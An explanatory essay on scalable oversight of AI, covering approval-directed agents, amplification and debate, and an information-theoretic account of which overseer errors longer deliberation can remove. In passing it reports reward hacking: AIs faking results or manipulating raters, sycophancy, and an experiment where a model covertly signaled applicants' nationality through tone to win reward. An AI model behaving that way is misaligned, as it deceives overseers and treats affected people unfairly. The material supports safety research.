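# Questions that more thinking cannot settle: limits of information and limits of reasoning in the oversight of AI

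## Why AI training might rely on an overseer who thinks for a long time

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to judge, and so train, AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check unaided. Under several proposals, developers would train the AI on the verdict a person would reach after long thought, or with many AI assistants doing part of the thinking, instead of the verdict that person would give immediately. The overseer is the person or group whose judgment is used to train or approve the AI. Deliberation is any further reasoning, by people or machines, from evidence the overseer already has, without any new observations.

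Thinking longer helps a lot with some questions and hardly at all with others. An AI that learns from an overseer's carefully considered judgments will also learn the mistakes in them, so it matters which mistakes more thinking can remove.

### Training on human ratings

A machine learning system improves by adjusting itself toward a signal of success. In the board game Go, the rules supply that signal, since anyone can count the score. Most useful work has no such rule, so people have to supply the signal themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a practical way to do this. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network called a reward model then learned to predict their choices.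 It scores every moment of a clip, and the difference between two clips' totals determines the predicted chance that a person will pick the higher-scoring one. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance, and a gap of three points to 95 percent. The robot trained against those scores while the contractors continued to rate new clips. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior that the researchers saw no clear way to specify by hand.

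People can recognize a backflip in two seconds, but they can't recognize a good economic policy, a secure computer network or a well-designed transit system that quickly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do the job nor take in enough of it to judge an attempt. If developers collect quick ratings anyway, the AI learns whatever raises the ratings. User satisfaction, for instance, is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit, but an AI that optimizes it hard enough may fake good results or manipulate people into giving high scores. Chatbots already show a mild version of this problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, cites sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they probably want to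 hear, as a case where human ratings reward the wrong thing.

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for training AI on the results of its actions instead of on human ratings, in an essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its consequences. An AI trained this way, they argue, "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human", so they want rewards to come from the environment. For example, a human rater would have marked down a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

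A game of Go, however, ends within hours and has a perfectly specified score. The long-term health of a transit system has no such score, and Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone training an AI on it would wait ten years for each new data point. Someone therefore has to judge plans for such work before the results are in, and developers can only choose how good to make that judgment.

### The approval-directed agent

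Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote both the 2017 and the 2018 paper, had proposed one answer in 2014. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to deliberate on every decision, because the agent can learn to predict the overseer's ratings from a sample of cases in which the overseer did deliberate.

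A goal-directed agent, by contrast, might consider taking its user's brain apart if told to learn the user's wishes as accurately as possible. *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay comparing goal-directed and approval-directed agents, uses this case to show the appeal of approval-direction. The user would not approve of the plan, so an approval-directed agent does not carry it out. The essay treats shutdown in the same way. An approval-directed agent that believes it could serve its users better by staying on will still switch off if the overseer rates switching off more highly.

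This safety limits how well the agent can perform. An approval-directed agent takes an action only when the action looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so it can do no better than the weaker of the two. At chess, it would play the moves its overseer considers strong. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the overseer thinking for a long time, because better-considered ratings allow the agent to perform better.

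It also depends on what the overseer knows. According to *Abstract approval-direction*, the overseer must know everything the AI knows and nothing more. Suppose an AI must choose between two closed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To train the AI well, the overseer has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time the AI has to think. She does not have to find out where the diamond is, and she should give the AI a high rating for choosing the likelier box even when that box turns out to be empty.

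Proposals differ in how much deliberation they ask of the overseer. If the AI learns from real verdicts, a real person has to deliberate, and *Abstract approval-direction* suggests sessions of about a week in which people work together with existing AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues, whose recent method derives from Christiano's idea, would let the overseer's rating draw on more, including prediction markets, tournaments or "entire research projects". A research project can include experiments, which go beyond deliberation. But they would exclude the actual outcome of the agent's action from the rating.

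One of their experiments shows why. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and the loan decision was based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When a separate AI rater judged the rewriting step by how it looked, and the model was trained on each step's own reward, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then scored each rewrite by the decision that a fixed copy of the decision-making model reached from it. Under this scoring, the model learned to earn reward in a way the overseer would never have endorsed, by signaling nationality through tone and writing more warmly about some applicants than others.

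So safety, as well as the long wait for real results, can give designers a reason to reward an action for its expected results and ignore its real ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept the drawback that Silver and Sutton complain of, and concede that their own method would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's surprising move. They think current systems probably do not need the method, which they intend for later systems whose plans people could no longer check reliably.

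### Amplification and debate

A week of one person's time is not much for a hard question. Amplification is a way of strengthening the overseer by letting her split a question into parts and delegate the parts to AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues sketch how it would work for a comparison of two transit designs:

1. The overseer receives the question of which design is better.
2. She splits it into three: which design is more useful to the city, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each.
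3. She gives each sub-question to a separate copy of the AI, and each copy sends back an answer.
4. She weighs the three answers against one another and writes a verdict.
5. Developers train the AI to produce that verdict directly when it receives the original question.

Then the cycle starts again with a slightly better AI. At first the AI answers at random, so the overseer gets no help and the AI learns to copy the simple answers she can give alone. Once it can give those, she can use them to build harder answers, which the AI then learns too. Copies of the AI can also split their own sub-questions. The one about usefulness, for example, leads to a forecast of ridership, which leads to a count of how many people use the present system. If all goes well, the trained AI approximates a vast team of copies of the overseer. Each copy thinks only briefly, and the hope is that together they get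 as far as one person would with enormously more time.

The 2018 paper did not test that hope on questions of this kind. Its experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program as the overseer. In one puzzle, the AI received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where a given item would end up after many shuffles. The program split the question in half, asking where the item would be after half the shuffles and then where the remaining shuffles would take it. The AI learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. This shows that the training cycle can be stable, but Christiano and colleagues say it gives no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

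Debate replaces the staff of assistants with two AI systems that argue for opposite answers before a human or weaker AI judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which the two systems take turns making short statements, the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and each system trains to win. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every argument about every destination, because the debaters narrow the dispute to the point that decides the answer. In a small experiment, an AI judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit.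 It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9 percent of the time. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), later trials of debate have had mixed results, with some finding no gain in judges' accuracy and others a clear one.

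### A rating is a prediction and a value judgment

Whether the overseer works alone, with assistants or as the judge of a debate, she ends up producing a rating, and a rating of a plan has two ingredients. Before she can call one transit design better, she has to predict what each would cause: how many people would ride, how often the trains would fail, how far construction would run over budget. She also has to decide how good those results are, for example whether faster trips from the suburbs are worth two years of torn-up streets downtown. In symbols, her rating of an action *a* is

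rating(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *E*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability she gives each outcome if the AI takes the action, U is how good she judges that outcome to be, and *E* is the evidence she has.

The backflip raters could ignore the first ingredient, prediction, because their clips showed what the robot had done and they only had to say whether they liked it. Rating requires more prediction when the important consequences are further off. If an action is safe to try, developers can reduce the need for prediction somewhat by letting the AI act and showing the overseer the early effects. But the first month of building work is little help in predicting ridership in year ten, and early effects are still outcomes, which an AI may learn to stage.

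Thinking for longer can improve both ingredients. The overseer may notice that her cost estimate left out maintenance, or that she weighed delays more heavily for one group of riders than for another. But thinking cannot add to *E*. If nobody has ever counted how many people cross the river each morning, and nothing else on record reveals the number, her ridership forecast will lack that information. Delegating the forecast to a thousand assistants who have read the same documents won't supply it. Missing facts can affect a rating through the prediction even when the overseer's values are settled and her reasoning is flawless.

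Suppose an AI gives its overseer a 40-page mathematical proof and the design for a metal bracket made of a newly developed alloy. She has to say whether the proof is correct and whether the bracket will crack within ten years of use. She has the drawings, the composition of the alloy and the loads the bracket will carry, but nobody has yet put the alloy through years of repeated stress. After an afternoon with each, she is about 70 percent confident in both. She then gets another thousand hours to think.

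An overseer who spends a thousand hours checking a 40-page proof has 25 hours for each page. Every step is in front of her, and she can learn any mathematics she lacks or ask assistants for help. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, where debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference simple enough for the judge to check. A thousand hours may not be enough if the 40 pages are very dense, but each hour can bring her closer to a definite yes or no on whether the proof is correct.

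The early hours of thinking help with the bracket too. She can recompute the stresses, catch a slip in the units and look up how related alloys have aged. She might even find that the part is too weak to carry its load on the first day, which would settle the matter. If it passes those checks, she eventually finds that everything she has read is consistent both with the bracket lasting ten years and with it cracking in six. She may still have several hundred hours left, and it would be better to use them in a laboratory, loading and unloading a sample of the alloy until it breaks.

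## What makes a question limited by information or by computation

An ideal reasoner is a thinker who instantly draws every conclusion the evidence supports. It works from the evidence in hand, which is everything the overseer has observed or can read when she judges. It would know from the 40 pages whether the proof is correct, but it could not tell from the file on the bracket whether the bracket will crack.

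A question is computation-limited if an ideal reasoner could answer it from the evidence in hand but the actual overseer has not yet done so. It is information-limited if even an ideal reasoner could not answer it, because the evidence fits more than one answer. In a mixed question, more thinking would remove some of the overseer's uncertainty, but only a new observation would remove the rest. The question about the bracket was mixed while she was still finding mistakes in the units, and became purely information-limited once she had found them all.

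How hard a question is does not determine whether it is limited by information or by computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Unlimited computing power would decrypt them and reveal the opponent's plans, so the question of what the opponent plans is limited by computation, even if no real computer could break the code in a century. The same question would be limited by information if the opponent used a one-time pad, a cipher that shifts each letter by a random amount, using a key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every message of that length then fits the intercepted letters under some key, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the real one.

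The two intercepts would look equally random to an analyst. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. If strong generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no observer with realistic computing limits can tell their output from true randomness without the seed, but an ideal reasoner could try every seed. An overseer therefore can't tell just from being stuck whether her question is limited by information or by computation.

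### How much of the uncertainty thinking can remove

Most uncertainty is partial, so it helps to measure it. Suppose the overseer gives a probability to each possible answer and is scored once the correct answer is known. Under log loss, a standard score, her loss is −log₂ *q* bits, where *q* is the probability she gave the correct answer. The loss is zero if she gave it 100 percent, one bit if she gave it 50 percent and two bits if she gave it 25 percent.

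Write *p*(*a*) for the ideal reasoner's probability of answer *a*, and *q*(*a*) for the overseer's. The ideal reasoner's probabilities are the best available on this evidence, and judged by them, the overseer's expected loss is

expected loss = Σ *p*(*a*) × −log₂ *q*(*a*)

Adding and subtracting log₂ *p*(*a*) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

expected loss = Σ *p*(*a*) × −log₂ *p*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*a*) × log₂ [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

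The part that contains only *p*, which we call the floor, is the entropy of the ideal reasoner's answer, the loss that even the ideal reasoner expects. The part that compares *p* with *q*, which we call the gap, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the overseer's answer from the ideal one. The gap can't be negative. Since ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1 for every positive *x*, the sum of *p* × ln(*q*/*p*), which is the gap with its sign reversed, is at most the sum of *q* − *p*, which is zero. The gap is zero only when the overseer's probabilities match the ideal reasoner's.

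Catt (2026) gives this derivation for forecasting in *On the Limits of Prediction* and concludes that a better method can reduce only the gap. The forecaster needs more information to lower the floor. Deliberation also affects only the gap, because it changes *q* but not the evidence. At best it closes the gap, and it can widen the gap if the overseer reasons badly.

Suppose the evidence supports a 70 percent probability that the bracket will last ten years, but a second overseer says 40 percent. She loses 1.32 bits if the bracket lasts and 0.74 if it cracks, so her expected loss is 1.15 bits, of which 0.88 are floor and 0.27 are gap. She also gives the proof a 60 percent chance of being correct, which it is. The ideal reasoner is certain that the proof is correct, so the floor is zero and thinking can remove all 0.74 bits of her loss. The table compares her with the overseer who was 70 percent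 confident in both after an afternoon's work.

| Question | Overseer's probability | Ideal reasoner's probability | Expected loss (bits) | Gap, removable by thinking | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket will last | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Bracket will last | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Proof is correct | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Proof is correct | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

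The first overseer's 70 percent is already the best probability her evidence allows for the bracket. For the proof, the same 70 percent leaves 0.51 bits that she can remove by reading further.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that the split holds for every proper loss, not only log loss. A proper loss is a scoring rule under which people do best by stating their honest probability. Under squared error, for example, the pessimistic overseer's expected loss on the bracket is 0.30, of which 0.09 is the gap and 0.21 is the floor. Thinking can remove 30 percent of her loss under squared error but 23 percent under log loss, so anyone stating the removable share has to say which score they used.

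A good track record does not show that the gap is small. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half of all cases belong to a type where the event happens 90 percent of the time, and half to a type where it happens 10 percent of the time. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases. But using the types would cut the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.09. The forecaster could have made that improvement by thinking more if the type was written in the case file, but otherwise would have had to gather more information.

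### Two proofs that the ceiling holds

One way to prove that thinking can't get below the floor uses no probabilities at all. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, represents an observer's perception as a function that takes each situation *s* to what the observer perceives in it, here written view(*s*). Any verdict the observer computes from her perceptions then has the form *f*(*s*) = *g*(view(*s*)), where *g* is whatever procedure she uses. If two situations *s* and *s*′ look the same to her, then

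*f*(*s*) = *g*(view(*s*)) = *g*(view(*s*′)) = *f*(*s*′)

and she reaches the same verdict in both.

The same file could exist in two worlds, one where the bracket lasts ten years and one where it cracks in year six. The procedure *g* gives the same verdict on identical files, whether it is an afternoon's thought, a thousand hours of it or a debate among a million assistants. So if she says yes or no, she is wrong in one of the two worlds. Adding coin flips to the procedure does not help. Mahran counts the random choices as part of the situation, so for any given run of coin flips the verdicts still match, and she approves the bracket that will crack exactly as often as the one that will last.

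The lemma puts no such limit on the proof, because the text of the 40 pages determines whether the argument is valid. The same pages can't contain a valid proof in one possible world and an invalid proof in another. Only one of these is possible, even if an overseer who hasn't finished checking may feel that both are.

The lemma shows that some errors are unavoidable without showing how common they are. For that, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, use mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y*), which is the average number of bits by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Besides running experiments on AI models that answer factual questions from memory, they prove a limit on what longer reasoning can achieve there. Let *A* be the correct answer to a given question, *M* the trained model, *T* the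 transcript of everything the model produces while it thinks, and *R* the final response. Then

I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *T*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*)

The proof goes as follows:

1. In each round of thinking, the procedure chooses its next query from the question and the earlier replies.
2. The model's reply depends only on the model and the query.
3. So once *M* is given, *A* appears nowhere in the probability of any round. Multiplying the rounds together shows that, given *M*, the transcript carries no further information about *A*. In symbols, I(*A*; *T* | *M*) = 0.
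4. The information that *M* and *T* jointly carry about *A* can be added up in either order: I(*A*; *M*) + I(*A*; *T* | *M*) = I(*A*; *T*) + I(*A*; *M* | *T*). Step 3 removes one of these terms and I(*A*; *M* | *T*) can't be negative, so I(*A*; *T*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*).
5. The response depends only on the question, the transcript and perhaps some random choices, so the same argument gives I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *T*).

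The same result holds if we replace the language model *M* with the overseer's evidence *E* and let *T* be everything that people and assistants write while they deliberate. It requires that everyone involved works from *E* and that the deliberation doesn't bring about the answer. An assistant who mentions a fact the overseer had no access to gives her a new observation, even if nobody left the room to find it. If the question is whether she will approve the plan by Friday, she can settle it by deliberating, because her decision determines the answer.

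Checking a proof helps, even though it only processes what is already on the page and so, by the same inequality, adds no information. This is consistent with the theorem because mutual information counts everything an unlimited reasoner could extract. An encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with the opponent's plans, although a general can use only the decrypted text. Xu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, usable information. They fix the set of prediction methods available to an observer, then subtract the lowest expected log loss that any of those methods achieves with the data from the lowest that any achieves without it. If the set includes every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. For an observer with limited methods, the encrypted text may contain almost no usable information and the decrypted text a great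 deal, so computation can create usable information. But a limited set of methods never achieves a lower loss than the full set, and the full set's lowest loss is exactly the floor.

To turn the limit into an error rate, Zhao and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers. Picking out the right one takes log₂ *m* bits, of which the response supplies at most I(*A*; *M*). The uncertainty that remains consists of whether the response is right, which is worth at most one bit, and of what the answer is if the response is wrong, which is worth at most log₂ *m* bits. Rearranging gives

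P(error) ≥ 1 − [I(*A*; *M*) + 1] / log₂ *m*

For 1,000 equally likely answers, log₂ *m* is 9.97. If the model has stored no information about the answer, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/9.97, or about 90 percent, however long it thinks. The bound is loose, since blind guessing errs 99.9 percent of the time. If the model has stored five bits of information about the answer, which is roughly the average when it has memorized half of such answers, the bound drops to 40 percent.

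The bound is strong only when there are many possible answers and none is much more likely than the rest. If one of the thousand has a 95 percent probability, a model that always gives that answer is right 95 percent of the time with nothing stored about the particular case. For a yes-or-no question, log₂ *m* is 1 and the formula gives no limit. The floor is a better guide for the bracket, because if the evidence supports a probability of 70 percent, anyone who has to answer yes or no should expect to be wrong at least 30 percent of the time.

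### Three grades of missing fact

An overseer who knows that a question is information-limited can tell that she needs an observation, but not where to get it. That depends on whether someone has already recorded the missing fact, whether an experiment could reveal it, or whether it lies in the future.

The alloy's manufacturer may have years of unpublished test results in a filing cabinet. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues concerns facts like these, which are recorded somewhere but unknown to the reasoner. Their standard case is an "arbitrary fact" such as a particular person's birthday. Unless the model saw the date in training, it can't work it out, because neither the question nor other people's birthdays give any clue to it. The remedy is to look it up. Access to an outside source *O* raises the ceiling from I(*A*; *M*) to I(*A*; *M*, *O*), and more thinking can then help the model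 search well and combine the results. In their experiments, thinking for longer improved the model's performance only when it had a search tool.

If nobody has ever put the alloy through repeated stress, existing records won't help, but a testing machine can produce the missing fact in weeks if it runs the right test. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which no amount of the wrong kind of data helps. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. Every measurement so far comes from one region, where the readings are random and unrelated to the coin. In a second region, each reading shows how the coin landed. A million more readings from the first region would leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, but a single reading from the second would remove it. Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying which ways of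 gathering data are available. A company with a thousand test reports on its old steel brackets could be in a similar position if the new alloy fails by a different mechanism.

Some missing facts do not exist yet. How many people will ride a new transit line in its tenth year depends on decisions that nobody has made, such as where employers will put their offices. The city can wait, or it can collect evidence that correlates with future ridership, for instance by running a trial bus service on the same route. Catt measures how much the available evidence reveals about a future value, and calls the result forecastability. If forecastability at a given horizon is no more than a small amount ε, no method can beat the long-run average distribution by more than ε. A nearer date isn't always easier to predict. A series with a yearly cycle might be predictable up to seven months ahead and again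 from eleven to thirteen months ahead, but barely predictable in between.

The inequality of Zhao and colleagues also holds for experimental and future facts, because its proof requires only that the thinking draws on the evidence in hand. Their assumption that other facts give no clue fits these cases less well. Related alloys indicate something about a new one, and last year's ridership indicates something about next year's. The stored information is then above zero, and the 90 percent error rate is too pessimistic.

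A single question can also depend on several kinds of missing facts. A laboratory can measure the alloy's fatigue strength now, but whether a tenant will hang something heavier from the bracket in year seven is a fact about the future.

### Chance, ignorance and questions without an answer

An older distinction separates chance from ignorance, which machine learning researchers call aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On the usual account, more data would remove the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that researchers use these words for several different mathematical quantities, which is one reason not to borrow them here. Another is that this distinction doesn't match the one between information and computation. An overseer who hasn't checked a proof is uncertain because of ignorance, even though she already has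 all the data she needs. A question limited by information can stay open because of ignorance, chance or both.

Suppose the grain structure of the bracket's metal is either sound or flawed, and the available evidence makes it 75 percent likely to be sound. A sound bracket has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years and a flawed one has a 10 percent chance, so the overall chance is 70 percent. Looking at the grain under a microscope would lower the floor from 0.88 bits to 0.47. The pessimistic overseer's loss of 1.15 bits therefore has three parts: 0.27 that she can remove by thinking, 0.41 that she can remove with the microscope, and 0.47 that neither can remove. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that the loss splits this way in general, and note that what counts as irreducible depends on what the predictor can observe.

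The last 0.47 bits may not be fundamentally random. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is deterministic given enough microscopic detail and random only relative to a model that leaves that detail out. In standard quantum mechanics, by contrast, the moment at which a radioactive atom decays is random within the theory itself. A better instrument could in principle reduce the first kind of randomness but not the second, and deliberation can't remove either.

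Other questions stay open because they have no correct answer. Suppose a contract requires that the bracket not "fail" within ten years, and in year six it develops a hairline crack that never grows. Someone who knew the position of every atom in the metal might still be unable to say whether it had failed, because the word isn't precise enough. An information-limited question, by contrast, can be settled once all the facts are known. The parties can settle this one only by deciding what counts as failure, for example any crack longer than two millimeters. Until they do, there is no correct answer against which to compute log loss. Some of an overseer's value judgments may be like this. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct answer to how many months of torn-up streets a faster commute is worth. If there isn't, an overseer who deliberates at length still has to choose an answer,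 and another overseer could choose differently without making a mistake.

### Whether ideal reasoners have to agree

The floor and the gap both depend on the ideal reasoner's probability, and it isn't obvious that there is only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept: a reasoner's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and when new evidence comes in, the reasoner should set the probability of every possibility it excludes to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor. Neither norm fixes the prior, the probabilities the reasoner starts with. The two norms alone therefore don't determine whether someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, should be more confident that the next one will be black, because some coherent priors make that confidence rise and others make it fall.

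Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want further rules, such as spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to, but that rule has long been controversial. If the subjective Bayesians are right, two ideal reasoners can read the same file and never agree.

The measured gap depends on which ideal reasoner is used as the standard. Suppose one ideal reasoner gives the bracket a 70 percent chance of lasting and another gives it 50 percent. The pessimistic overseer's estimate of 40 percent has a gap of 0.27 bits by the first standard but only 0.03 bits by the second, which would leave her almost nothing to gain from more thinking.

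The distinction between the two kinds of question is more robust. Every coherent prior gives probability 1 to whatever the evidence logically guarantees, so all ideal reasoners agree that the proof is correct, and Mahran's lemma needs no prior. The common scaling factor preserves ratios, so a reasoner who starts out twice as confident in one possible world as in another stays twice as confident in it if the evidence excludes neither. The bracket question therefore stays open for every reasoner who began by treating both outcomes as possible. Someone who was certain from the start that the bracket would last has an answer, but did not get it from the evidence.

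The objection is stronger against easy questions. Strictly speaking, the available evidence fits more than one answer to almost any question about the physical world. For example, an engineer's records don't logically rule out a steel rail crumpling under the weight of a cat. To treat the question as settled, she has to judge that the remaining probability is too small to affect her decision, and that judgment does depend on a prior.

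In well-studied cases, the conclusion depends very little on the prior. Suppose two reasoners suspect that a coin has heads on both sides. One starts at 10 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, and both otherwise assume that the coin is fair. After five heads in a row, the first is at 78 percent and the second at 3 percent. Neither can persuade the other, because both have already drawn every conclusion their evidence allows. After fifteen more heads, both are above 99.9 percent. A disagreement that comes from priors therefore takes more information to resolve, unless objective Bayesians are right that some priors are mistaken and argument can expose the mistake.

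When developers train an AI on an overseer's considered judgment, the natural standard for that judgment is what an ideal reasoner would conclude starting from her prior. The gap between the two measures how far she is from what she would conclude with unlimited time. If two companies gave the same file to perfectly careful overseers with different priors, the overseers could reach different verdicts without either finding an error in the other's reasoning, and the companies would train their systems on those different verdicts.

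## Calculations that work like observations, and how far old evidence can be made to go

An ideal reasoner knows the result of every calculation immediately, but a real overseer has to run a program, wait, and read the result off a screen, much as she would read a measurement off an instrument. Some questions therefore seem to need an observation when they need only computing time. People also make the opposite mistake and assume that a clever enough reasoner could find answers that the evidence doesn't contain.

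### The unknown digit of pi

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage discussed a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. One such digit is the decimal digit in position 10³⁰, far beyond any that a computer has reached. The definition of pi determines this digit, so an ideal reasoner would know it and the question is computation-limited. A sensible person with no time to compute it gives each of the ten digits a 10 percent chance. Her log loss is then 3.32 bits, which more thinking could in principle reduce to zero.

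Standard probability theory doesn't allow her that sensible answer, because it requires her to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what she already accepts, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as a missing tool, because a reasoner whose beliefs respect basic logic has no room for uncertainty about logical facts. To obey the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit first, even if, as Savage noted, the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year that a more realistic theory would let her treat a statement as possible until she knows it to be false. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone. For example, a chess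 player can see the whole position and knows the rules, yet her estimate of her chances changes as she works through the possible replies.

*Logical Induction*, a longer paper from a year earlier (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm works like a market with a separate share for every statement of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price is the probability that the algorithm gives the statement. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through proofs one after another. The algorithm has to set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, provided a computer can carry out the trader's strategy fairly quickly.

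That one requirement has many consequences. For example, if the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 20 percent over a long series of digits, and only a tenth of them were 7s, a trader could grow rich by repeatedly selling those shares. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 percent, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. A trader could profit from such a method, so the prices would have to take it into account.

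Most shares pay nothing for a long time, because nobody has yet proved or refuted the statements they are tied to. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the market values them in the meantime. The valuation takes into account every way of labeling statements true or false that fits simple logic and the proofs found so far. For example, once the prover has shown that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total.

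Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities become coherent in the limit, and that the algorithm learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. These long-run guarantees don't establish how good a particular price will be by a given date, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. But they show that the bettor's 10 percent is a reasonable answer for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

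### When a calculation behaves like an instrument

The bettor now pays for a program that is right 95 percent of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to show any of the other nine digits. It shows a 7, which by Bayes' theorem raises her probability for 7 from 10 percent to 95 percent. If a second program, written independently and just as reliable, also shows a 7, she can be 99.97 percent confident. The same arithmetic applies to two imperfect laboratory instruments, and in both cases it fails if the errors aren't independent. If a bug caused the first result, for example, running the same program again will only repeat it.

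Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models AI reasoning as an observation of this kind. Gans is an economist, and his model is meant to explain why an AI system can be excellent at one task and confidently wrong at a similar one. The tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the correct answers at scattered points. Between two known points it interpolates. If the points are a distance *X* apart and the task lies at distance *d* from one of them, the expected squared error is

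*v* = *d*(*X* − *d*) / *X*

In the middle of a gap of length 2, the error is 0.5. In the middle of a gap of length 8, it is 2. When the AI reasons, it receives an additional reading of the correct answer, with a random error of variance *s*. Combining the reading with what it already had leaves an error of

*vs* / (*v* + *s*)

With *s* = 1, reasoning reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.33 in the short gap and from 2 to 0.67 in the long gap, so it helps more in the long gap, where the AI knew less to begin with.

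Gans uses this formula both for retrieval and tool use and for longer search and repeated attempts at an answer, so it does not separate information from computation. In his model, the AI's quick answer is already the best possible given what it knows, and the error in the new reading is independent of that knowledge. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues implies that no amount of reasoning from the same knowledge could produce such a reading. Taken literally, then, the formula describes an AI that looks something up. It can represent pure thought only if the AI's quick answers leave some of its knowledge unused.

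The difference matters when someone extrapolates. With *n* independent readings, *s* shrinks to *s*/*n*. Ten readings would cut the error in the long gap from 2 to about 0.10, and a hundred to about 0.01. An overseer who recomputes a digit of pi by one independent method after another approaches certainty in this way. But if she rethinks the bracket a hundred times, every attempt starts from the same file and lacks whatever the file leaves out.

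### Answers that are present but out of reach

SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. A laptop can compute a fingerprint in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint except to guess files until one matches.

Suppose the alloy's manufacturer has put one bracket through a full ten-year fatigue test and wants to keep the result secret for now, but be able to prove later that it didn't change its story. It writes a short file containing the word "lasted" or "cracked" followed by 128 random bits, and publishes the file's fingerprint. Publication changes the overseer's question about the test result from information-limited to computation-limited. There are about 7 × 10³⁸ possible files, and the fingerprint almost certainly fits only one of them, so an ideal reasoner would know the result immediately.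 But a machine that tried 10²¹ files per second would need about 22 billion years to try them all, so in practice the overseer knows no more about the result than she did before.

Without the random bits, she could fingerprint both words and see at once which one matched. If the manufacturer later releases the file, she can check it against the fingerprint just as quickly.

An overseer therefore has to ask separately whether her evidence settles a question in principle and whether any deliberation she could actually carry out would settle it. The answer to the second question can change as methods and machines improve. Mathematicians had spent at least a century on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, when OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that one of its models had solved it in 88 hours. According to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange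 new territory*, the company published claimed solutions to at least 372 other open problems a month later. If the proofs are correct, reasoning alone could always have solved these problems. Someone might also find a way to reverse SHA-256, since nobody has proved that reversing it is hard. But no advance in mathematics will let anyone read a message encrypted with a one-time pad without the key.

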